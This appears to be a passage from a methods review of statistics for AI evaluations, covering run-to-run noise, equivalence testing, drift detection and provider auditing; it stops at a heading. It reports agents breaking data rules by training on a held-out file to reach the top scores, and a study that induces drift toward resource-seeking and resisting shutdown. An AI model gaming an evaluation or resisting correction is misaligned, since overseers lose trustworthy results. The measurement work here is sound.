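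Evaluators can also make fewer comparisons, provided they choose them before seeing the results. Comparing nine models with one baseline requires nine tests, whereas comparing all ten with each other requires 45. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the baseline for yes/no questions about 200 research papers. It analyzes the results with a mixed model and Dunnett's test, which corrects for repeated comparisons with a single baseline. Four other models did not differ significantly from the baseline, but this doesn't show that they were equally good.

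Mandujano Reyes extends the paired test to any number of models by splitting each score into an overall mean, an effect for the model, an effect for the question, and leftover noise. With two models, this is equivalent to the paired test. In a simulation of four equally good models answering 400 questions, uncorrected tests of the six pairs found at least one false difference 19% of the time, and a Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4%. The uncorrected rate would have been 26% if the six tests were independent, but they overlap because each model appears in three of them.

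On the 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, an overall test showed that the six small models were not all equally good (*p* = 0.0005). A version that ignored which question each answer belonged to gave much weaker evidence (*p* = 0.013). Of the five pairs that differed significantly before correction, three remained significant with either Bonferroni or Holm. With a mixed model and Bonferroni, only two did, because the third pair's *p*-value was 0.0034 and the threshold was 0.0033. Holm's threshold for the third-smallest *p*-value is 0.0038, so that pair would have remained significant with Holm. A ranking that depends on the choice of correction deserves little weight.

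### Twenty successes in twenty trials

Suppose a model attempts 20 different tasks once each and succeeds at all of them. The usual standard error is √(1 × 0 / 20), which is zero, so the 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%. Taken literally, this means the model can never fail. With 19 successes, the interval runs from 85% to 105%, even though a success rate cannot exceed 100%.

Better formulas have existed for decades. The Clopper–Pearson interval excludes success rates that would make the observed result too unlikely. For 20 successes in 20 tasks, it runs from 83.2% to 100%, because a model with a true success rate of 83.2% would succeed at all 20 tasks 2.5% of the time (0.832^20 is about 0.025). The Wilson interval uses the normal approximation but calculates the standard error from each candidate success rate instead of the observed one, which gives 83.9% to 100%. A Bayesian analysis that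 initially treats all success rates as equally likely gives 83.9% to 99.9%. By any of these methods, a perfect score on 20 tasks is compatible with a failure rate of about one in six, which may be far too high for a safeguard.

Bowyer and colleagues found collapsed and impossible intervals like these on real benchmarks of 15 and 20 questions. They then tested the methods on tens of thousands of simulated evaluations with known true accuracies. Even with 100 items, the normal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, also did poorly because resampling 20 successes can only produce successes. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals did well at all sample sizes, while Clopper–Pearson intervals tended to be wider than necessary. For paired comparisons of two models with few items, only the Bayesian methods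 did well.

The Bayesian methods had an advantage in the main simulations because the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution they assumed. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated stronger or weaker models but kept the uniform assumption, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal-approximation intervals.

Counting repeated trials as separate items is especially misleading in a suite this small. In a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) finds that this mistake gives a standard error of 2.5 points instead of 7.3.

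### Borrowing strength across tasks

When each task has only a few results, an evaluator can improve the estimates by using results from the other tasks. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes partial pooling, which moves each task's estimate some way towards the average. Suppose the tasks in a suite have an average success rate of 60% and vary moderately around it, and the model succeeds in all five trials of one task and all 50 trials of another. Estimating each task separately gives 100% for both, while combining all the tasks gives 60% for both and ignores real differences between them. Partial pooling gives estimates between 60% and 100%.

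How far each estimate moves toward the average depends on how much evidence its task provides. If the pattern across tasks counts as much as ten extra trials with six successes, the first estimate, based on 5 successes in 5 trials, becomes (5 + 6) / (5 + 10), or 73%. The second, based on 50 successes in 50 trials, becomes (50 + 6) / (50 + 10), or 93%. A hierarchical model estimates from the data how much weight to give the pattern. If the tasks vary widely, the average is a poor guide to any one of them, so the estimates move less.

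Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present HiBayES, a software package from the UK's AI Security Institute for fitting such models. They designed it partly for costly agent evaluations with fewer than 20 results each. It can nest trials within items, items within subject areas and subject areas within AI models, and it estimates all these levels together.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. An average over all items would be about 78%, close to the reasoning score because most items tested reasoning. The HiBayES estimate of overall performance was midway between the scores for the two areas, with an interval wide enough to span both. The midpoint comes from weighting the areas equally, which an evaluator could also do without a hierarchical model. The wide interval is more useful because results from two areas are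 weak evidence of how the model would do in a third.

Luettgau and colleagues also claim that HiBayES needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates everything in one model. That reason is insufficient, because Mandujano Reyes's mixed model also does this and still needs a correction. Partial pooling helps by pulling lucky and unlucky scores towards the average, which produces fewer large false gaps, but it does not guarantee a particular error rate. Luettgau and colleagues' rule for declaring two models equivalent is riskier because it requires only that one model's interval lie inside the other's, which can easily happen when one of the models was tested on very few items.

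### Assumptions that may be wrong

These methods gain precision by adding assumptions, which may be false. The basic mixed model assumes that each item is equally difficult for every AI model, but an item may be easy for one model only because it was in that model's training data. Bayesian methods also need a prior, which represents what the evaluator considers plausible before seeing the results, and critics object that the choice of prior is subjective.

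Defenders reply that the assumptions are at least written down, so other people can examine them. For example, Luettgau and colleagues describe the HiBayES priors as mildly informative, but readers can see from the published equations that the prior for the coding and reasoning example is narrow. Under it, subject areas typically differ from the overall average by only about 0.1 in log-odds, or 2 to 3 percentage points near 50%. The actual scores were 37 points apart. The data easily overrode the prior because there were thousands of items, but with 20 per area, the same prior would have pulled the two estimates almost together and hidden a large difference.

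Evaluators can also test some assumptions against the data. On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants, Luettgau and colleagues found that AI models usually passed or failed all their attempts at a task. A standard binomial model fits this pattern badly, and a beta-binomial model, which allows success rates to vary more, had better estimated accuracy on new data. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work, reports a similar check. The researchers fitted statistical models with and without pooling across the five tasks. They compared the participant-level versions by how well each predicted results left out of the fitting, and chose the pooled one.

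Other mistakes affect the standard errors. Mandujano Reyes at first gave the mixed model a random effect for each subject but none for each question. Every AI model had answered questions in every subject, so the subject effects largely cancelled out of the comparison. The standard error of the gap between two models was 1.57 points, no smaller than in an unpaired comparison. Adding question effects reduced it to 1.30.

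However, a model can fit well even when the explanation behind it is wrong. Qiu grouped the questions in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, by subject and difficulty level, and treated each group as a common source. The formula predicted that drawing whole groups would multiply the standard deviation of the score by 3.14, reasonably close to the measured 2.87. But the questions had no known common sources. The extra variation arose because the mix of subjects and levels changed from draw to draw, and it disappeared when Qiu kept the mix fixed. An evaluator who trusted the fit would have looked for more sources, when balancing the existing questions was enough.

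## Experiments that repeat a run or change its set-up

To plan a comparison, evaluators need to know how much a score varies when they change nothing, which they can learn only by running the same agent on the same items again. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, 120 times.

The researchers tested three open-weight models, Qwen3-32B (a medium-sized general model), DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained further as a coding agent) and the much larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two harnesses, at its usual temperature and at temperature zero. They wrote one harness, the minimal nano-agent. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers had used it in training. The researchers ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

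The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. This range tends to widen as evaluators add runs, so the standard deviation is more useful. It was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At the median, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.5, or 2.1 points, so two runs of the same agent will differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time. If a developer tests an old and a new version once each, a 2-point gain is therefore weak evidence that the new version is better.

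With the usual 80% power, detecting a true gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36. A run used 213 million tokens on average, so the 1-point comparison would take about 15 billion tokens across both agents. These figures apply only to benchmark accuracy on these 500 tasks.

The three models are well behind the current frontier, but newer models' scores also vary between runs. For *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to speed up 32 scientific programs and scored them by the share of running time saved. Over three runs, the standard deviation of the score was 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 points for Tencent's Hy4-Preview. Three runs are too few to tell whether one model is steadier than the other.

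### Why identical runs diverge

At temperatures above zero, the software draws each token at random from the probabilities that the model assigns, so we expect runs to vary. At temperature zero, it always takes the most probable token, so in theory every run should be identical. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, however, the standard deviations at temperature zero were 1.0 to 1.8 points, and no combination of model and harness varied less at temperature zero than at the usual temperature.

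Rounding partly explains why repeated runs can produce different outputs. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. If a computer kept only three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 would come to 100 when added from left to right, but to 101 if it added the two small numbers first. A provider's server handles many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers inside the model. Different hardware can also change the order. The resulting errors are tiny and usually harmless, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one is more probable, and the model may then continue from a different text.

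Agent runs diverge early. With DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at the usual temperature and 56 at temperature zero, in records many thousands of tokens long. In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero, on a task to add a method to the web framework Django, began with the same 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent looked only in the file that seemed likely to contain the code, put the method in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

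Setting the temperature to zero can also change the performance that evaluators are trying to measure. DeepSWE-preview's average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in nano-agent and from 34.4% to 19.2% in R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2's hardly changed. Evaluators who chose zero to reduce noise would have made DeepSWE-preview much weaker without making its results less noisy.

An agent's results also depend on the machine it runs on. Suppose a project's tests take 55 seconds on an idle machine and 65 on a busy one, and the limit is 60. On the busy machine the agent gets a timeout instead of a pass, and it may discard a correct repair. Too little memory can also kill a program. Liu and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much machine noise affects scores that depend on speed. Rescoring the same finished programs changed an agent's overall score by about 1.5 points, and the unmodified original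 programs measured between 0.92 and 1.02 times their own baseline speed.

Liu and colleagues replace a run if an infrastructure or provider failure stopped it before it produced a valid result, but they count timeouts and running out of memory as the agent's failures. This also penalises agents that happened to be given a poor machine. Evaluators can reduce the problem by measuring processor time instead of elapsed time and by running every agent on every machine, so that a slow machine affects them all.

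### Short tool calls and long tasks

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, come to nearly the opposite conclusion about reruns. They used 150 items from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model calls the right software functions with the right arguments. They ran two Llama models and Gemini 3.5 Flash ten times each at temperature zero. Across the ten runs, the result changed on only 1 item for the smaller Llama, 3 for the larger one and 4 for Gemini, or 0.7% to 2.7% of the items. Only one of the smaller Llama's 1,500 answers had a different result from its other answers to the same item. They conclude that evaluators should spend their money on something other than reruns.

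The number of items does not explain the difference. The scores in this study had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.8 points on 150 items, and scores on more items should be less noisy. With 500 similar items, the standard deviations would be about 0.1 to 0.4 points, compared with 1.0 to 1.8 on the 500 items of SWE-bench Verified at the same temperature.

Task length probably explains much of it. A function-calling item ends after one reply, and the grader checks only the function names and arguments. An attempt at a SWE-bench task involved 31 tool calls on average, and each call depended on the earlier ones. If each call had a 1% chance of diverging materially, 27% of attempts would diverge at least once. Some of those attempts would still end in the same result, since an agent can recover from a bad step or reach a correct fix another way.

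Chen and colleagues warn against applying their result to agents that work over many steps. But the two studies also used different models, servers and graders, and neither tested the same model on both kinds of task, which would be the obvious test. By contrast, *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) reports low variation between runs with only 32 coding sessions per agent. However, it averages scores from LLM judges and formal checks, and an average can be steady while individual sessions vary a good deal.

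Chen and colleagues recommend testing different prompts instead of repeating the same one. They reworded the items without changing their meaning, for example by removing extra spaces or adding a general instruction to use the tools. The paper's appendix gives item-level figures for reruns, and on that scale rewording caused about 4.5 times as much variation as rerunning for the smaller Llama, 1.7 times as much for Gemini, and no more for the larger Llama. The paper reports that rewording caused 11 to 58 times as much variation, but that ratio is misleading because it compares the standard deviation of differences on single items for rewording with the standard deviation of differences in the average over 150 items for rerunning. Averaging cancels out most of the variation. No model's overall accuracy differed by more than 2 points between wordings.

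### How often a recorded pass fails to recur

An agent's average score can stay steady even when it solves many tasks only some of the time. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) repeated 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, five times with each of five current models. Depending on the model, 18% to 46% of tasks had results in more than one of three bands (pass, partial and fail).

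In one task, on annotating genetic variants, GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect recorded score, but its five repeats scored 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0. The five models had 84 recorded passes on the repeated tasks. For 20 of these, the repeats fell in more than one band. For another four, the repeats agreed with each other but not with the record, including a Gemini pass where all five repeats scored zero. So 24 of the 84 passes (29%) had at least one repeat in a different band from the record. The grading programs did not cause these differences, because they gave the same verdict every time on the same saved output.

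Sediqin and colleagues used five public runs per task on Terminal-Bench and treated the earliest as the recorded one. Of the 180 recorded passes, 68 (38%) were unstable, meaning that at least one of the other four runs failed. The chance that a single rerun of a recorded pass fails is between about 9%, if each unstable pass had one failure in its four reruns, and 38%, if all four failed. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest models in the comparison, had 43 recorded passes, of which 21 were unstable.

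Measured instability can differ between sets of repeats. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed bands on 25% of 87 tasks in one set. In another set, which used 50 of the same tasks and the same settings, it changed bands on 46%. Sediqin and colleagues take this as a sign that five repeats are a small sample. But at the first set's rate, about 13 of the 50 tasks would be unstable, and they found 23. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference, so something in the model's service or the test environment may have changed.

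In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) repeated a single task hundreds of times. An agent received a working program that predicts which American flights will leave late, and could run up to 40 experiments to improve it. The researchers then scored the resulting program on a million flights the agent had never seen. The score, called AUC, is the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. The original program scored 0.7148.

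The main study combined three harnesses with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. The pairings' average scores differed by at most 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation between runs of one pairing, which was 0.0107. In comparisons based on the average of three runs per pairing, the weaker pairing scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. Telling apart the two most different harnesses on a given model would take 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model. The variation between runs came almost entirely from the agents writing different programs, since retraining a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002.

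The noise looks worse here than on SWE-bench Verified partly because there is only one task. A standard deviation of 1.5 points for an average over 500 tasks corresponds to about 34 points for a typical single task. Averaging keeps the overall score on a large suite fairly steady, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the agent can do one particular job.

### Changing the harness or the budget

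Changing the set-up on purpose can matter far more than chance. These are the average scores from Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment at each model's usual temperature:

| Model | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.4% | 23.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |

Devstral-2 beats DeepSWE-preview by 32 points in nano-agent but by only half a point in R2E-Gym, which is well within the noise. Repeating the R2E-Gym run any number of times would not have shown how much better Devstral-2 can do. The reason for the drop is unclear because the harnesses differ in both design and budget: R2E-Gym allowed 100 tool calls per attempt and nano-agent allowed 500.

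The harness also affects the measured gap between a stronger and a weaker model. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka replaced GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3, the average score rose by 0.0152 in the pi harness but by only 0.0055 in OpenCode. The difference between these gains was statistically significant, though the researchers had not chosen in advance which harnesses to compare.

The way a harness handles memory can decide how well a model does on long tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated computer networks when the harness used compaction, which preserves the relevant parts of earlier work as the interaction gets longer. OpenAI is describing its own model, but the effect is plausible because a long attempt can produce more text than a model can take in at once. Changing the harness can also make new scores unsuitable for comparison with earlier ones. When METR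 moved its time-horizon tests to new software, it retested models in the new set-up instead of comparing new scores with old ones.

Safeguards are part of the set-up too. The provider's safety system stopped three of Claude Opus 5.5's 32 runs on Accelerate Bench because it classified their content as related to cybersecurity or biology. Liu and colleagues counted these as failures, which gave the model a score of 59.4%, compared with 65.6% on the other 29 tasks. The 65.6% is closer to what the model can do, although a customer would get something closer to 59.4%.

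Deliberately raising the token budget, as the AI Security Institute did in its network tests, gives better evidence of the budget's effect than observing which runs use more computing. In the flight-delay study, runs that used more of their computing allowance tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 within pairings. But an agent may carry on for longer because its search is going well, so giving every run more computing might not help.

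A larger token budget may raise an attacker's success rate but also increase the average number of tokens needed per success. Suppose that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt lifts the success rate from 5% to 8%, and that every attempt uses its full budget. One success then takes an average of 200 million tokens with the smaller budget and 1.25 billion with the larger one. An attacker who can retry freely should therefore prefer many short attempts, unless the network is impossible to break into within 10 million tokens. For this reason, OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost per success as well as the success rate.

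### Using repeated runs in a release decision

Variation between runs matters most when a score is close to a threshold. Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 50% or more on a test of dangerous abilities, and the model's true average is 51%. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a single run will score below 50% about a quarter of the time, while the average of nine runs will be below 50% only about 2% of the time. But a developer who can run the test three times and report the lowest score will report a score below 50% about 58% of the time. The protocol should therefore fix both the number of runs and how to combine their scores.

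The average may also be the wrong figure to compare with a threshold, since an attacker can retry and an unsupervised agent has to succeed every time. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it would solve 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time.

With a limited budget, it makes sense to measure the noise with a few repeats and then try a second harness before paying for dozens more runs in the first. The second harness may change the score by 20 or 30 points, while going from 9 runs to 36 reduces the standard error from 0.5 to 0.25 points. But when the question is whether a small update made the model worse in a fixed set-up, more repeats are the only way to detect a change of a point or two on the same tasks.

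Evaluators who report the best of several attempts should first check how the agent achieved it, because the highest-scoring run is especially likely to have broken the task's rules. In the flight-delay study, 10 of the 312 runs in the main experiment broke the data rules, for instance by training on a file reserved for evaluation, and these included the seven highest-scoring runs. Excluding all ten lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changed the differences between the pairings' averages.

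### What repetition cannot reveal

A result can be wrong even if it recurs in every repeat. Of the 84 recorded passes on Agents' Last Exam, 64 had repeats that stayed in one band, but 45 of these failed at least one of Sediqin and colleagues' other checks. In some cases, the researchers reran the benchmark's own grading program on the saved output and it did not confirm the pass. In others, the agent had written down the right answer with no sign of having worked it out. The 45 also include passes that the researchers could not check because the grading program would not run offline, so some of them may have been deserved.

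Even a sound and stable result may not extend beyond the data used to measure it. Across 446 runs that obeyed the rules, the agents' flight-delay programs improved on the original by an average of 0.0280 on flights from 2006, and none scored below it. The agents had tuned their programs on data from the same year. On flights from 2007, the average improvement was 0.0092, and 33 of the programs did worse than the original. Another 446 runs scored on the 2006 flights would only have made the estimate of 0.0280 more precise.

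## Comparison with the recorded outputs of an earlier model

When a developer updates a model, the outputs it stored from testing the previous version are a ready-made reference. It can compare the new version's outputs with them to check that the update has not made the model worse. After release, evaluators can make a similar comparison to check that the model users receive is the one that passed the tests. In both cases, evaluators have to decide how large a difference matters, because even an unchanged model's outputs vary between runs.

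### Testing for sameness

Suppose a developer sets an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points because it judges that a smaller change in accuracy would not matter to its customers. The new version scores 0.5 points lower than the old one. This drop is not significant whether the standard error is 0.6 or 1.5 points.

Concluding in both cases that the versions are equally good would be a mistake. With a standard error of 1.5 points, the developer would miss a real loss of 2 points about three-quarters of the time. Smaller and noisier tests are less likely to show a significant difference, so a developer who treats the lack of one as a pass has a reason to test less.

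In an equivalence test, the evaluator starts by assuming that the versions differ by at least the margin, rather than that they are the same, and looks for evidence that the difference is smaller. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a loss of 2 points or more and one against a gain of 2 points or more. Both succeed when the 90% interval, which is the observed change plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, lies entirely between −2 and +2 points.

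| Observed change | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.6 | −1.5 to 0.5 | Equivalent within 2 points |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | −3.0 to 2.0 | Undecided |

A developer who would welcome any improvement can drop the test against a gain and look only at the lower end of the interval.

Showing that two versions are equivalent takes a lot of data. In the earlier example of two models that differ on 16% of 500 items, the standard error was 1.8 points, so the 90% interval is almost 6 points wide and cannot fit inside a 4-point band whatever the result. To have an 80% chance of passing when the two versions really are equal, the developer needs about 3,400 items, even with a paired comparison.

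The developer should choose the margin before seeing the results, and should base it on how much a loss would harm users rather than on what the test can detect. Small losses can also add up. If each of five successive updates lowers accuracy by 1 point, each may pass a test against its predecessor with a 2-point margin, but the fifth update will be 5 points worse than the original. The developer can guard against this by also comparing each update with a fixed older version.

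### Comparing a model with itself

*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) applied an equivalence test to methods that make models cheaper to run, such as storing their weights with fewer bits. An LLM judge rated answers to 220 prompts on a scale of 1 to 7, and Kaplan set the equivalence margin at 0.3 points before the run. The unmodified model answered every prompt twice, and Kaplan compared each cheaper version with the average of the two ratings. The true difference between the two unmodified samples is zero, so any measured difference between them is noise. For Qwen2.5-7B, the measured difference was −0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.08.

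The 4-bit version of Qwen was equivalent to the original, with a difference of 0.01 (−0.10 to 0.12), while a 3-bit version lost 0.70 points. In speculative decoding, a faster model drafts tokens and the full model accepts or rejects them, which in theory leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged. For Llama-3.1-8B, the measured difference was −0.14. This was statistically significant, because its interval of −0.27 to −0.01 excluded zero, but too small to matter, because the whole interval lay inside the margin.

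Most of that loss came from 40 hard problems in mathematics and programming, where the loss was 0.46 points. A model can therefore pass on average and still be worse on the work that some users care about most. For the hard problems, the data do not support Kaplan's claim that the 4-bit versions matched the originals within 0.3 points in every subject area. The interval for 4-bit Llama ran from −0.46 to 0.44, which is too wide to show equivalence.

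### An instrument for detecting drift

In a later paper, Kaplan adapted the method to a model's dispositions, which are stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests. Retraining a model for one purpose can change its other behaviour, so safety results from before the retraining may no longer hold. Thirty questions, each in six wordings, test whether the model seeks more resources or access than its task needs. Another thirty test whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and 35 harmful requests test whether it refuses. An LLM labels each reply as aligned or not, and drift is the change in the percentage of aligned replies between the two versions of the model. Kaplan pairs the versions' replies to the same wording.

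Each version answered every question twice. On the self-interest questions, the 95% interval for the difference between the two sets of answers excluded zero for two of the 40 versions and settings, which is the number expected by chance.

This shows that the method seldom finds drift where none exists. To check that it finds real drift, Kaplan created some. The main model, Qwen3.5-9B, received further training on 6,000 medical questions, with subtly harmful answers to a chosen share of them. The reference was the same model trained on correct answers only, so that the comparison would isolate the effect of the harmful content. Qwen3.5-9B can reason before it answers, and Kaplan tested it with reasoning on and off. These are the changes in aligned replies to the self-interest questions, in percentage points:

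| Share of harmful answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model seemed unaffected until harmful answers made up 90% of its training data. With reasoning off, the same weights drifted steadily further as that share grew. In a separate experiment with 75% harmful answers, 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to reduce the drift from 21 points to 5. Users often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so a comparison made with reasoning on is poor evidence of how the model will behave for them.

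At the 75% level with reasoning on, the 90% interval for the change ran from −2.9 to 0.9 points, within the equivalence margin of 5 points. At the 25% level with reasoning off, the interval ran from −9.2 to 0.3 points. The second interval includes zero, so the change is not significant, but it also extends beyond the margin, so the result does not establish that the change is equivalent to zero. The larger losses at higher levels suggest that the change is real.

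Unlike the margin in the earlier paper, the 5-point margin was not fixed in advance. Kaplan treated 5 points as "no effect" when planning the experiments but calculated the equivalence results afterwards. Of the eight self-interest comparisons without detectable drift, five pass with a margin of 5 points but only three pass with a margin of 4. Kaplan publishes the smallest margin that each comparison would pass, so readers can apply their own. The intervals for the reasoning-on series leave out differences between servers, which moved the unmodified model's results by up to about 3 points. An extra loss of that size would put the 75% result outside the margin.

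A single overall score would have hidden the drift. In a preliminary run covering seven dispositions, the fully harmful version's score fell by 2.6 points overall, which was within the noise, but by about 18 points on self-interest. The study used two small models (the other was Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase), and Kaplan induced the drift on purpose, so the study is weak evidence of how much ordinary updates change a large commercial model.

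### Checking which model a provider serves

Accuracy is a blunt tool for checking a model's identity, since two models can be equally accurate and still answer differently. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole distributions of outputs instead. Suppose a prompt has two acceptable one-word answers. The reference model gives each of them half the time, while the served model gives the first 90% of the time. Both models are always right. But two answers from the reference model match with probability 0.5, two from the served model match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and one from each match with probability 0.5. The distance between the models is the sum of the two within-model figures minus twice the between-model figure:

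0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32

The distance between identical distributions would be zero. For longer texts, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two outputs have the same character. An auditor can find out how large a distance chance alone would produce by shuffling the outputs between the two groups many times and recalculating the distance each time.

In the summer of 2024 they applied the test to 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model), all offering versions of Meta's Llama. Eleven produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers tested. Together AI's endpoints all passed. Failing the test did not necessarily mean worse performance. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in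 the gap between their accuracies.

Later methods are much cheaper and more sensitive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and record the model's probabilities for the most likely next tokens. This can reveal a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. Over more than four months, they monitored 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on models with public weights. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these probabilities.

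*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's output text. It uses prompts for which two candidates for the first output token are almost equally probable. These near-ties make repeated runs diverge, but they are also good detectors of small changes to the model, because a slight shift in probability can change which token is chosen.

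Neither method has an equivalence margin, and a harmless software update on the provider's servers can set off either of them, so they are best used as alarms that prompt evaluators to repeat the real evaluation. Evaluators need these alarms because serious faults can go unnoticed. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

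*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with providers that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. If a provider does this for 10% of requests and the substitute is 20 points less accurate, average accuracy falls by 2 points, which a test of a few hundred items will usually miss. Distribution tests have a different problem, because honest providers also change the outputs when they choose their own temperatures, repetition penalties and hidden instructions. When the researchers allowed for 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, Gao and colleagues' test and a newer one based on ranks never detected a 10% substitution from 200 requests.

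The company's own method relies on a provider's settings tending to affect every response, while a substitute model produces individual responses that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. An auditor runs the advertised model locally and measures how unlikely each response is under that model. The auditor then adjusts for one temperature across the whole batch and counts the responses that are still unusually unlikely. On 26 endpoints with no substitution, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. The method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 tests, but in one test it never detected the advertised model's predecessor. The company adapted the rival tests itself, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

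A dishonest provider can also recognise an auditor's unusual prompts and send those to the genuine model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns. Audit prompts should therefore look like ordinary requests.

Outsiders cannot run a closed model locally, so they need outputs recorded earlier for comparison. An evaluator with access before release could store ten replies to each of 25 ordinary prompts and repeat the prompts once the model is public. The stored replies have to come from the configuration the developer intends to release, because a version without safeguards will differ from the released model by design.

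### When stored outputs stop being a fair reference

A comparison with stored outputs is fair only if nothing but the model has changed. If the grader has changed, evaluators can regrade the old outputs. If some items have changed, they can compare only the unchanged items. If the harness has changed, they have to run the old model again, which is impossible once its provider has withdrawn it.

METR (2026) faced most of this when it released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. It moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, increasing the total from 170 to 228. METR re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to how they used tools, and some had been far from the frontier when they came out.

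To isolate the effect of the software, METR compared five models on the old tasks in both systems. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, where o3's time horizon was 94 minutes, compared with 78 in Inspect. The other three showed no significant difference, which again does not prove that there was none. On the new tasks, three models had very similar horizons in both systems. METR concludes that most of the changes come from the new tasks and random noise, and a relatively small share from the software.

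These are two of the models that METR estimated with both versions:

| | Old version | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 preview) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Ratio | 16 | 59 |

Dividing GPT-5's new estimate by GPT-4's old one gives a ratio of 25, which matches the ratio from neither version. METR says that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals, but this is weak evidence of agreement because those intervals were wide. The old interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

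Changes to the analysis can also make results incomparable. METR (2026) later corrected a mistake in its statistical model. The correction lowered the horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. A correction like this requires no new runs, but evaluators have to recalculate the old estimates along with the new ones. If they plan to switch to a new harness, they should run the old model in it before the provider withdraws that model.

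### Inherited faults

None of these precautions can show that the earlier model performed well. In Kaplan's experiment, the reference was the version of Qwen trained on correct medical advice. With reasoning off, its refusal rate on harmful requests was 31 percentage points lower than the original Qwen's, although its training data contained nothing harmful. A version that matched this reference exactly would show no drift, yet would comply with far more harmful requests than the original Qwen. Evaluators should therefore check a sample of stored outputs against answer keys or experts' judgements before adopting them as a reference.

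## Audits of answer keys and tests

In an audit, qualified people recheck a benchmark's items to decide whether each answer key or test is right. An audit is strong evidence that a particular item is faulty, because the auditors can give reasons that others can check. It is weaker evidence of how many items are faulty, since that figure depends on which items the auditors examined and how strict they were. Audits published in 2026 found faults in a large share of the items examined, even in benchmarks that experts had vetted before release.

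### Coding tests that reject correct work

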